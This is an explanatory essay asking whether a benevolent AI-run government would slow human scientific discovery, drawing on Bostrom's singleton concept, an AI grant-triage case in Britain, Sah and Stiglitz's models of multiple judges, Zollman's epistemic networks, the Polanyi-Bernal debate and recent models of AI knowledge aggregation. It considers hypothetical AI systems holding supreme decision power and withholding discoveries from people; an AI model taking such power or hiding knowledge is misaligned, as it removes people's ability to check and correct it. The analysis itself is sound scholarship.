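# Would a Benevolent AI-Run Order Slow Human Scientific Discovery?

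## What an AI-run order would be and what counts as slower discovery

An AI-run order is a society in which AI systems make most public decisions, including which research is funded and which is allowed. Philosophers have discussed such societies since at least the early 2000s, usually in connection with war, freedom or human survival. The narrower question for science is whether people under a benevolent AI government would learn less about the world, or learn more slowly, than people in a society with many competing centres of power and judgement.

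A benevolent system is one that aims at people's good rather than its own power or survival. It may still make mistakes, just as a doctor who wants only her patient's recovery can prescribe the wrong drug. Most of the worry about science under benevolent rule concerns mistakes of this kind.

The harm in question is epistemic stagnation, a lasting fall in the rate at which a society gains knowledge or corrects its false beliefs. One poor decade does not count. The definition includes correction because a society could gather new facts quickly while keeping a false theory that explained none of them.

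### Forms of an AI-run order

In the simplest form of an AI-run order, one system decides everything. For example, a single model reads every grant application in the country, and an applicant it rejects cannot get a grant from anyone else there.

A government could instead run many copies of one system, say one for each research council. This would be less plural than it looks, because the copies share their training. If a flaw led the health council's copy to undervalue a chemist's idea and turn it down, the chemist could apply to the energy council, but its copy would probably undervalue the idea too. A mistake that several judges make because they share training, data or incentives is called a correlated error. Different instructions, different files and some randomness in their output will make the copies disagree to some degree, but how much has to be measured by experiment.

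Or one government could employ several differently built systems, each trained by a separate team on separate data. Their errors would overlap less, but would still overlap to the extent that the teams used the same text and methods. The government would still set the total budget and could overrule any of the systems.

The limiting case is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. An AI-run order does not have to be one. If AI governed Portugal and people governed Spain, Portuguese physicists could still read Spanish journals or move to Madrid.

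Bostrom listed several protections against stagnation that exist in a world of competing states but would be missing in a bad singleton. A stagnating state may fall behind its competitors, which may intervene or invade. Some of its people may emigrate. Science from abroad filters in, and the example of more flourishing societies can inspire reform or revolution.

Bostrom also warned against imagining a singleton as a huge, rigid, unimaginative bureaucracy. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regions to reduce the risk of stagnation. "Single" therefore describes only the top level, and much depends on what that level permits beneath it. A singleton could also arise without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same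 values or goals. By the same reasoning, AI systems from rival companies could gradually converge until there were fewer independent judges than systems.

### What exists today

Nothing close to an AI-run order exists. Albania has come nearest in name. Its government launched Diella, an AI avatar, as a chatbot in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the overseer of all public procurement, but the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for it, according to the Tirana Times. In September 2026 the economy minister still described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn, in the state Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Two months later Rama announced that work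 on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin, and people will still make the decisions, according to the same agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

A smaller British case went further, because there the software's decisions took effect. CRANE is a network of academics that distributes money for cybersecurity research with support from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in one call before any person saw them. The call appears to be CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, which offered up to about £580,000 in total. Academics protested, and within two weeks the network had promised to review all the applications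 again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). This is about as much authority over research as a public body has so far openly given to AI, and people outside the process got the decision reopened. Whether anybody could do the same in an AI-run order would depend on its design.

### Three things that "discovery" can mean

The question of whether AI rule would slow human discovery could be about how many discoveries humans make, how many they can use (whoever made them), or how many they understand.

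Suppose a country's chemists discover ten new antibiotics in one decade. Doctors can prescribe all ten, and specialists can explain how eight of them kill bacteria. In the next decade, an AI system runs the laboratories. Human chemists find two antibiotics, the AI finds forty, and doctors can prescribe all forty-two. Specialists can again explain how eight of them work. Discovery by humans has fallen by four fifths, while the number of discoveries available to humans has more than quadrupled. The number of new antibiotics that specialists understand is unchanged, but their share of each decade's total has dropped from 80% to 19%.

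Small changes to the story reverse the results. If the AI teaches well, specialists may be able to explain thirty of the new drugs, although people found only two of them. If it withholds twenty because it considers them too easy to turn into poisons, the knowledge exists but no human has it. Mathematicians already face a similar situation after AI systems produced a series of proofs in 2026.

The quantity that matters depends on the worry. A patient with an infection cares about the forty-two drugs and hardly about who found them. Someone who fears a society that cannot check its government should care most about understanding, since people who cannot follow the evidence are unlikely to catch a mistake in it. A claim that an AI-run order would "slow science" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is meant.

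### How a benevolent order might slow discovery

One suspected mechanism is the loss of rival centres, meaning funders, states, universities or laboratories that can back an idea after another has refused it. Where none remains, a single refusal, however honest, leaves an idea without support. Rival centres could also fade without anyone abolishing them. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that high capital costs could concentrate AI in a few companies, which could then deny critical applications to firms they disfavour. A laboratory denied those applications would still exist but would lose most of its ability to back ideas.

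Another is the suppression of heterodoxy, meaning views that the ruling authority or most experts reject. An authority can end work on a theory it considers false without imprisoning anyone, by denying money, posts and publication to the people working on it. If the theory was true, the people who could have shown this will by then have taken up other work.

The remaining mechanism is dependence on a single authority. When one source answers nearly every question well, people have less reason to learn the subject or gather their own evidence, and fewer people check the source for errors. Carvalho describes part of this process, in which competition with AI may lead people to invest less in new skills and leave them with fewer successful human role models to learn from. He presents it as one element of an extreme and unlikely scenario in which an elite owns the AI. But the effect on learning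 could occur under any owner, including a benevolent one.

The definition of benevolence rules out none of these, because good intentions can lead to all of them. A well-meaning government might merge four overlapping research agencies so that more money reaches patients. It might refuse a grant to a theory it thinks is false, on the ground that another project would save more lives. And it would presumably answer people's questions as well as it could, which would make checking the answers feel like a waste of time.

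Benevolence does remove one motive for suppression, since a benevolent system would not silence scholars to protect its own position, as a ruler might. If most suppression in history came from that motive, its absence would matter a great deal. A benevolent system might also foresee its own errors and deliberately keep rivals alive, as Bostrom's good singleton does. But good intentions don't guarantee that foresight, and its absence would be very hard to repair in an order that no one could later change. Assuming benevolence also sets aside Carvalho's main question, which is who controls the people who control the AI, in order to see what problems would remain if that one were solved.

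### Patrons

Scientists need money, jobs, protection from people their results offend, and sometimes permission to work. Whoever supplies these is a patron, and the relationship is called patronage. Patrons used to be princes and churches, and are now research councils, foundations, companies and universities.

An AI-run order would be a patron that supplied nearly all of these things to nearly everyone. Historians have studied scholars who had one possible patron and scholars who had several, and they can trace what happened to an idea when a patron lost interest. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe fell out with his king and left Denmark in 1597. Two years later the emperor Rudolf II took him on in Prague, where Johannes Kepler joined him and later used Tycho's observations to work out the orbits of the planets. If Denmark's king had been the only patron in Europe, that work might have stopped.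 The standard example of science under a single patron is Trofim Lysenko's hold on Soviet biology.

The analogy is weak where it compares a benevolent AI to the patrons themselves. Historical patrons wanted glory, useful weapons or good horoscopes, and they understood little of the work they paid for. A benevolent AI would want none of these for its own sake and might understand the work better than the applicant. The analogy still applies to the scholar's position, in how many patrons a scholar can approach and what happens after the last one refuses.

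### The right comparison

The fair comparison for an AI-run order is with today's funders, journals and states, which are themselves cautious and partly centralised. Making it look bad beside a free market of ideas in which every promising theory finds a backer would be easy but unfair, because no scientist has ever worked in one.

UKRI, the British research funder, allocates more than £8 billion a year, and in seven years the number of grants it funds has halved while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The average application's chance of success has therefore fallen by roughly 70%. UKRI has responded partly by limiting who may apply. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes a doctoral training award for which each research organisation could submit only one application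 as lead, so the first round of rejection took place inside the applicant's own university. It also describes a shift towards fewer, longer awards for research on government priorities. UKRI promises to keep expert human judgement "at the heart of every decision".

That judgement is less steady than the phrase suggests. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. On a scale where 1 means that two people rank the applications in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, agreement averaged only 0.24 between individual reviewers and 0.38 between members of the final panels. The best of six openly available AI models agreed with individual reviewers at 0.19. With so much disagreement, good proposals often fail through bad luck, and a refusal from one set of reviewers is a weak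 guide to what the next set will think. A rejected applicant who can apply elsewhere may therefore still succeed.

Human panels can also favor the same kinds of projects for years. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other works on a language with few speakers and would need a year just to create the conditions for research. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if every panel does so, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. This could happen without a censor, even with several separate funders.

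Governments interfere more directly. In December 2025, the US National Institutes of Health ordered its staff to use a text-analysis tool to search for certain phrases, one of the changes to American grant review covered in *NSF Lowers Grant Review Requirements, NIH Hunts for Phrases* (2025).

Today's funders disagree about how to judge proposals. CRANE let software reject proposals outright. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has piloted an algorithm that flags immature proposals before peer review and suggests that a human overseer remove them (Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer). Under its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it in place of a full reading. If one of these policies is a mistake, the others limit the damage and help to reveal it.

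The comparison must also hold technology equal. An AI-run order with tireless machine researchers would make discoveries faster than the science of 2020 almost no matter how badly it chose its projects, so it should be compared with today's untidy mix of institutions equipped with the same machines. It would count as slower if it made discoveries more slowly than those institutions would, even if it was much faster than science in 2020.

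### What evidence can bear on it

Nobody can observe a society that has never existed, so all the evidence is indirect.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a second judge adds when the two judges' errors are independent. They cannot show that real AI systems meet those assumptions. Historical cases involve real patrons and consequences over centuries, but the cases are few, they differ in dozens of ways at once, and every patron was human. Statistical studies of censorship and isolation cover many more cases and can sometimes separate one cause from the rest. But they have to rely on imperfect measures of knowledge, such as counts of patents and book titles, and the censors they cover were seldom benevolent.

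Tests of current AI systems examine the relevant kind of judge, but the tasks are short, nothing depends on the verdict, and newer models replace the tested ones within months. Yusuf's six models were far from the strongest available when the results appeared. Observations of science since researchers took up AI involve scientists pursuing real careers, but they cover only a few years, and these scientists still have many funders and can ignore the machine's advice. If such studies find that ideas are narrowing, the freedom to refuse the advice has not been enough to prevent it. If they find no narrowing, the result may be partly due to competing funders that an AI-run order could remove.

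## Why several independent judges can find more than one good judge

A scientist who can apply to two funders has a second chance if the first rejects the proposal. Bad ideas get second chances too, so whether society gains depends on which bad ideas get funded as well. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) gave this problem its standard mathematical form in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assumed that every judge of projects makes mistakes, and asked how those mistakes add up when the judges are arranged in different ways.

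### Hierarchies and polyarchies

A judge can err by rejecting a good project or by accepting a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz call a system a hierarchy if a project goes ahead only when every judge approves it. For example, a lower office reads all the proposals and forwards the ones it approves, and a higher office chooses among those. They call a system a polyarchy if any one approval is enough, so a project that one firm turns down can still be taken by another.

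Let p be the probability that a judge accepts a given project, and suppose that two judges decide independently. A hierarchy accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy rejects it only if both judges do, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). For n judges, the acceptance probabilities are pⁿ and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With two judges, the gap between the formulas is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative. A polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and also more of the bad ones.

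The same expression, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the two judges disagree. When they agree, both systems do the same thing. They differ only over projects with mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy refuses. Suppose that a fraction α of projects are good, that each good one gains z₁ and passes a judge with probability p₁, and that each bad one loses z₂ and passes with probability p₂. The polyarchy's advantage per project is then

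2αz₁p₁(1 − p₁) − 2(1 − α)z₂p₂(1 − p₂).

This is the average profit from projects with mixed reviews. If it is positive, those projects are worth backing and the polyarchy does better. In the simplest case, where half the projects are good and a success gains as much as a failure loses, Sah and Stiglitz showed that the polyarchy does better whenever a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

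### A worked example

Research seldom fits the simplest case. Most new ideas fail, but a success can gain many times what a failure loses. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals are good. A good proposal is worth 100 units if somebody funds it, and a failed trial loses c units, counting money, laboratory time and any harm done. A human judge accepts good proposals with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.3.

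On average, one such judge funds 3.5 good ideas and 28.5 bad ones, for a total value of 350 − 28.5c, or 321.5 if c = 1. With the same c, if two judges must both approve an idea, they fund fewer bad ideas but miss half the good ones, and the total falls to 236.5. If approval from either judge is enough, the total rises to 406.6 even though they fund 48 bad ideas, because one success makes up for a hundred failures.

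If a single AI judge replaced the human judges and accepted good ideas with probability 0.95 and bad ones with probability 0.05, it would fund 4.75 good ideas and 4.75 bad ones. The yield would be 470.3, more than under any of the human arrangements. Even with a third human judge, and funding for any idea that at least one judge accepts, the yield is only 424.1.

But the three humans miss fewer good ideas. A good idea is lost only if all three reject it, which has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of happening, against 5% for the AI. They also fund about 62 of the 95 bad ideas. Their total value is 486.5 − 62.4c, and the AI's is 475 − 4.75c. The two are equal when c is about 0.2. When c is lower, the three humans produce more value than the AI, even though it is a much better judge than any one of them.

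| Who decides | Good ideas funded (of 5) | Bad ideas funded (of 95) | Value at c = 0.1 | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 3.50 | 28.5 | 347.2 | 321.5 | 65.0 |
| Two humans, both must agree | 2.45 | 8.6 | 244.1 | 236.5 | 159.5 |
| Two humans, either suffices | 4.55 | 48.5 | 450.2 | 406.6 | −29.5 |
| Three humans, any one suffices | 4.87 | 62.4 | 480.3 | 424.1 | −137.7 |
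| One AI | 4.75 | 4.8 | 474.5 | 470.3 | 427.5 |

So accuracy can outweigh plurality, and with these numbers it usually does. At c = 0.2, a good idea is worth 500 failed trials. That ratio might be realistic for trying out an idea for a proof, but it isn't for a large drug trial.

A tight budget helps the AI further. The three humans would need money for about 67 of the 100 proposals, and the AI for fewer than 10. Few funders could pay for two thirds of the proposals they receive. Sah and Stiglitz treat the case of a fixed number of projects separately, because an organisation with that limit has to pick the projects that look best and can't approve more.

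However, the example gives every good idea the same value. If the ideas the AI rejects are unusually valuable, perhaps because the most original work looks least like the work it learned from, losing 5% of good ideas could mean losing much more than 5% of their total value.

### What independence is worth

The 2.7% figure holds only if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that 6% of good ideas look wrong to every human judge, because they all learned the same textbook theory, and that the rest of each judge's errors are independent. Each judge still accepts 70% of good ideas, but three together now miss about 7.6%, and a hundred would still miss 6%. The AI then finds more good ideas than any number of these humans, even if failed trials cost nothing.

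Yusuf found wide disagreement among British reviewers, but this does not show how independent their errors are, because two reviewers can agree through shared skill or shared prejudice.

The same arithmetic applies to machines. A second copy of the AI that made exactly the same mistakes would not rescue any good ideas that the first rejected. But if a second AI were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, and either AI could approve a project, the two would together miss only 0.25% of good ideas. At c = 1 they would yield 489.5, more than any arrangement in the table. Researchers have to measure how close real AI systems come to this independence. In this example, a society with good AI judges has a reason to want more than one as long as the loss from a failed trial is below about 5.3 units. Above that, the second AI loses more by letting in bad ideas than it gains by saving good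 ones.

A human court of appeal helps under narrower conditions. The AI rejects about 90 bad ideas and, on average, 0.25 good ones. A human who reread all the rejections would recover 17.5 units of value but also let through 27 failures. The gain outweighs the failures if c is below about 0.65. The court would do better if applicants could tell which rejections were mistaken and appealed only those.

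Independent judges also give applicants new chances over time. If one human panel refuses a chemist, she may face different people the next year. If an AI refused her because of a flaw in its training, she would probably get the same answer every year until somebody fixed the flaw.

### Judges who adapt to the system

So far we have assumed that each judge has fixed error rates. Real judges would adjust their standards to the system around them, and Sah and Stiglitz worked out how. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its approvals and that another firm has already rejected some of the proposals it receives. It therefore sets a higher bar than an office in a hierarchy, which can count on the other office to catch its mistakes.

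Letting judges choose their own standards changes one of the main results. With fixed error rates, a worse pool of ideas makes the hierarchy look better, because there are more bad ideas to keep out. When judges choose their standards, both systems respond to a bad pool by becoming stricter, and the polyarchy still benefits from giving ideas a second chance. In an example with successes and failures of equal size, Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the ideas were good. Science surely meets that condition, though its successes and failures aren't of equal size.

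Judges can also use rules between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, which can require any level of agreement, and weighed the gains from more reviews against their cost. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually both inefficient. In the worked example, three human judges who decide by majority accept 78% of good ideas and 22% of bad ones. If c lies between about 2.3 and 12.3, they also do better than the same three judges under either extreme rule, although they never beat the AI.

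The AI's win in the example also depends on it remaining a good judge. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A very capable person at the top of such a system does a great deal of good, and an incapable one presumably does a great deal of harm. An AI-run order would replace its systems from time to time, and each replacement would put all of science under a judge with new strengths and faults.

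### When sharing results leads everyone astray

Sah and Stiglitz's judges decide without learning from the projects they fund. But scientists run experiments, read each other's results and change their minds, and this can lead a whole field to drop a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

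He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. By bad luck, both get mildly discouraging results, each of which had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse.

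All four hear about both results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again. They learn nothing about the new treatment from using the old one, so the mistake becomes permanent. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

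None of the four reasoned badly. But if the most hopeful researcher had seen just her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another trial, giving the researchers another chance to find the truth.

Zollman then ran the model on a computer for larger groups. Each simulated scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In every round, each scientist uses whichever method looks better, sees how it turns out, hears the results of linked colleagues, and updates that belief. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

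He compared three patterns of communication, with 10,000 runs of each. In a ring, each scientist hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring plus one person who exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone hears everything. Scientists in the ring reached the truth most often and those in the complete network least often, but those in the complete network were much faster when they succeeded.

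Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. The networks' success rates ranged from about 80% to 90%, and their average times to success from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. The share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Having one very well-connected person had no separate effect. This slightly favours central institutions, because in this model a hub does harm by spreading unlucky results widely, and a group in which everyone talks to everyone spreads them even more.

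This pattern occurs because sparse networks keep a run of bad results local. When the new method disappointed its users, about four times as many people changed their minds in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still trying the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

### How far the result reaches

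Zollman had made the methods in his model very hard to tell apart. The old one worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with many other values, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and vanished when it worked 52.5% of the time or more.

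Larger groups hardly needed the protection either. With Zollman's original success rates, 100 scientists found the truth in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the ring. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would wait about a hundred times as long to gain 0.88 percentage points.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equal, the researchers are few, or each round brings little data. On easier problems, it only slows everyone down. They never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, but they pointed to related models in which more communication helps. In one, scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, and in another, biased researchers try to win the rest over.

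How much this limits Zollman's result depends on how closely real research resembles the cases where that result holds, and Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows. They mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at harder searches for high payoffs. New fields tend to have few researchers and little data, so the problems where early consensus is dangerous may include some of the most important ones. This is a guess about real science that the simulations can't confirm.

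Rosenstock and colleagues also object that hiding good data is a strange way to deal with having too little of it, and this objection matters more for an AI-run order. Scientists could instead share everything and demand more evidence before they give up on a method, or some of them could be stubborn enough to keep testing it. In all the models they discuss, a community must keep testing both options for a while. In a passage that Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* reproduces, Zollman himself later warned that although limited information and extreme starting beliefs each help, having both makes the disagreement too stable and leaves the group worse off than either would alone.

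Rival centres can keep a neglected method alive, because a laboratory with its own money can continue after everyone else has stopped. A central authority could do the same by ordering a tenth of its laboratories to keep testing whatever the rest had abandoned, and Zollman's model doesn't rule that out. But the model has only one abandoned method. Real science has thousands, so the authority would have to choose which to retest from among ideas it already thought were probably wrong.

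### Polanyi, Bernal and the limits of a planner

Scientists in Britain were arguing about whether a centre could make such choices long before anyone simulated them. The physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal became the best-known advocate of planned research with *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He started from waste, writing in the preface that the frustration of science showed itself as disease, "thankless toil, and premature death for the great majority" (quoted in Tyabji's *Science or Society?*, 1999). His 1938 essay, also called *The Social Function of Science*, argued that the technical means to end hunger and most disease already existed, and that both persisted because of outdated political and economic systems.

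Bernal thought a planner could know what people needed and which promising lines of research lacked support, but could not foresee discoveries. He wrote that nobody can know all the factors where something new is coming into the world, and that science should supply a continuous series of radical and unpredictable changes. He held only that inexact knowledge is better than none.

He also did not want scientists to work under command. He wrote that they collaborate because each sees that he can reach his goal in no other way: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." A reviewer in The Spectator (1949) summed up his view as being that modern research can be free and efficient only if it is planned democratically and, to some degree, from the centre.

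His opponent was Michael Polanyi, a chemist at Manchester. According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union had appalled Polanyi, and Bernal's book prompted him to start the debate. Polanyi gave his fullest statement in *The Republic of Science* (1962), where he compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Giving each helper a separate pile of pieces would fail, because few pieces in any one pile fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can see what new pieces have become possible to place. If one person directed them all, Polanyi argued, the team would achieve no more than that person could alone.

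On this view, a planner lacks two kinds of knowledge. The first is the present state of science, which no single mind holds. Each scientist can judge only a small area and its neighbours, but these areas overlap all the way from astronomy to medicine, which lets a common opinion form. The second is where research will lead. In January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein, who started work half a century earlier, was even less able to foresee it.

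Polanyi had also seen planning from the inside. In 1945 a government committee asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. He helped compile the list for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect. One of the recommendations concerned analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to him, although he was a professor of chemistry there. He preferred that universities hire the most distinguished person available, whatever the subject. Manchester had hired four physics professors in a row this way, including Ernest Rutherford, each from what was then a rare speciality.

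Some of these arguments are weak. The failure of one part-time committee does little to support Polanyi's claim to have found an impossibility comparable to those in physics. The bomb is also a weak example, because a huge planned project built it, even if nobody had planned the physics behind it. Fehér objects that the jigsaw shows at most that central direction is unnecessary. To argue that it does harm, Polanyi used a different comparison, to a living organism that outside interference can easily damage.

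Polanyi's jigsaw analogy has another weakness. His helpers watch every move the others make, so they form a complete network, the kind that went wrong most often in Zollman's model. Mistakes with a jigsaw can be corrected because a piece somebody puts aside stays on the table and its shape still shows where it belongs, but a treatment everyone has abandoned produces no further evidence of whether it works.

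The problem Bernal raised also remains. Bernal and Mackay (1966) pointed out that American federal spending on research had been doubling every four years, which could not last, and that someone would need criteria for choosing between expensive projects. A country that can afford only one particle accelerator can't leave the decision about what to build to a thousand independent initiatives.

An AI planner would change the balance between the two men's arguments. A system that could read every paper in every field would overcome much of the first limit, since it would not be confined to one small area and its neighbours. Better forecasts would ease the second limit but not remove it, because experiments are needed only when their results cannot be foreseen.

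Polanyi did not mind whether research money came from a few sources or many, provided that each grant followed scientific opinion. He admitted that this opinion is sometimes wrong and may suppress original work for a time, but he accepted that risk in order to keep out cranks. The number of sources would then matter little, because twenty funders who all defer to the same opinion make the same mistakes as one would. An AI that held all the money could satisfy Polanyi's rule by following the specialists. If it overruled them wherever it thought it knew better, it might correct many of their errors, but a scientist whom it wrongly refused would have no other funder to turn to.

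## Models of a society that learns from AI

An AI government would answer people's questions as well as hand out grants, and much of what it told them would come from people's own writing. Since 2025, several groups of economists and computer scientists have modelled this loop, in which people learn from an AI that learns from people. Their models are small and leave out most of what scientists do, but they show what someone has to assume to conclude that such a society would know less.

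### Learning by repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for people to learn from each other. Everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they trust, usually including themselves. If p(t) is the list of estimates in round t, and T is a table of the weight each person gives to each estimate, then p(t + 1) = T p(t). Each row of T sums to 1.

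Suppose two researchers measure the same thing equally well and get 10 and 4. The best estimate from their data is the average, 7. The first researcher gives her own figure a weight of 0.8 and her colleague's 0.2. The second is more deferential and gives his own figure 0.6 and hers 0.4. After one conversation, their estimates are 8.8 and 6.4. After two, they are 8.32 and 7.36, and if they keep talking, their estimates converge on 8.

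The answer is too high because her measurement gets two thirds of the weight and his gets one third. They kept averaging as if each conversation brought new evidence, although there were only ever two measurements. Scientists can avoid this by exchanging data rather than opinions, but outside their own speciality they often have only opinions to rely on.

### Adding an AI to the conversation

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added an aggregator to this model, meaning a system that pools many people's beliefs into one answer and feeds it back to them. Its training weights, α, set how much each person's beliefs count in its training data. Its updating parameter, ρ, sets how much of its old answer it keeps each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person also has a level of reliance on the AI, β. If a(t) is the AI's answer in round t, then

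a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) × (people's beliefs in round t, averaged with weights α),

and each person's next belief is

(1 − β) × (the average of what their contacts believe) + β a(t).

The learning gap is the distance between the answer everyone settles on and the plain average of all the original signals. Without AI, the two researchers' gap is 1.

Now both of them have an AI, and their reliance on it is 0.5. The AI takes its first answer from their original figures, and they start consulting it after their first conversation. The table shows the answer they finally agree on, which should ideally be 7.

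| Training weights (her, him) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Medium (ρ = 0.5) | Slow (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 8.41 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 7.48 | 7.375 | 7.125 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 6.55 | 6.25 | 5.55 |

At medium speed, an AI that learns mostly from her leaves them further from the truth than having no AI would. Equal weights bring them much closer. An AI that learns mostly from him overcorrects to 6.25, but that is still nearer to the truth, 7, than the 8 they reach without AI. An aggregator can therefore help or harm the same two people, depending on its design. At this speed it helps if her weight is between about 0.13 and 0.67, and a weight of 0.4 gives exactly 7.

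The designer's choice of weights has a larger effect, good or bad, when the AI updates slowly. A slow AI keeps its first average of the measurements, while a fast one mostly repeats what the researchers have since told each other. The weight on her that gives exactly 7 is about 0.48 with slow updating, close to the equal weights that anybody would try first. With fast updating it is about 0.34, which a designer could find only by knowing how much the researchers' own conversations favour her.

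Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general result along these lines for a society with a majority and a minority whose members talk mainly to their own group. They looked for training weights that would shrink the learning gap however much each group relied on the AI, and at every level of segregation within a wide range. Almost no weights do this if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but a range of weights does if it updates more slowly.

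A majority twice as large as the minority should have two thirds of the influence on the final answer. In the model without AI, its share ranges from 67% to 80%, rising with segregation. An AI that gives this majority more than 80% of its training weight makes learning worse at every level of segregation. Favouring the minority helps only when segregation is moderate, at least if people rely on the AI lightly. A research field would resemble this society if members of its dominant school mostly read each other's work, and an AI trained on all the field's papers would learn mostly from that school.

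However, nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start, so the model includes the harm of fast updating but none of its benefits. A real medical AI that took five years to update after a drug was found to be dangerous would do a lot of damage. The threshold is a reason to worry about an AI that trains on data shaped by its own output, but it isn't a guide to how quickly an AI should respond to a new experiment.

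### One AI for every subject

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global aggregator with several local ones. In this version, each of two groups has first-hand knowledge of one topic and none of the other. Each topic has a local aggregator that trains only on the group that knows the topic, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

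To see why, suppose that, of the two researchers, she studies fish and he studies soil. The true value in each subject is 100, and each researcher starts at 0 in the other's subject. Without AI, they settle on 67 for fish and 33 for soil. With reliance and ρ both at 0.5, one AI with equal training weights gives 56 and 44. Two AIs, one trained only on her beliefs about fish and the other only on his beliefs about soil, give 87.5 and 75. The single AI can't match this because the two people's shares of influence add up to 100%. If it uses the same weights for both subjects, raising her influence on fish also raises her influence on soil, which she knows nothing about.

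But a single AI that gave her more weight on fish and him more weight on soil would do just as well as the two separate systems. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a global aggregator uses one set of weights for every topic. A system that has learned to give marine biologists more weight on fish partly violates that assumption. The result is therefore a strong argument against treating all opinions alike, but a weaker one against having only one AI.

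Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future research the case of several rival AIs that all serve everybody, which is the comparison that matters most for an AI-run order. Sah and Stiglitz's argument for a second judge, who may accept a good idea that the first has rejected, doesn't depend on Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis.

### How good advice could starve common knowledge

In the models described so far, people only pool what they already know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether people would keep finding things out. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. In their model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general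 knowledge.

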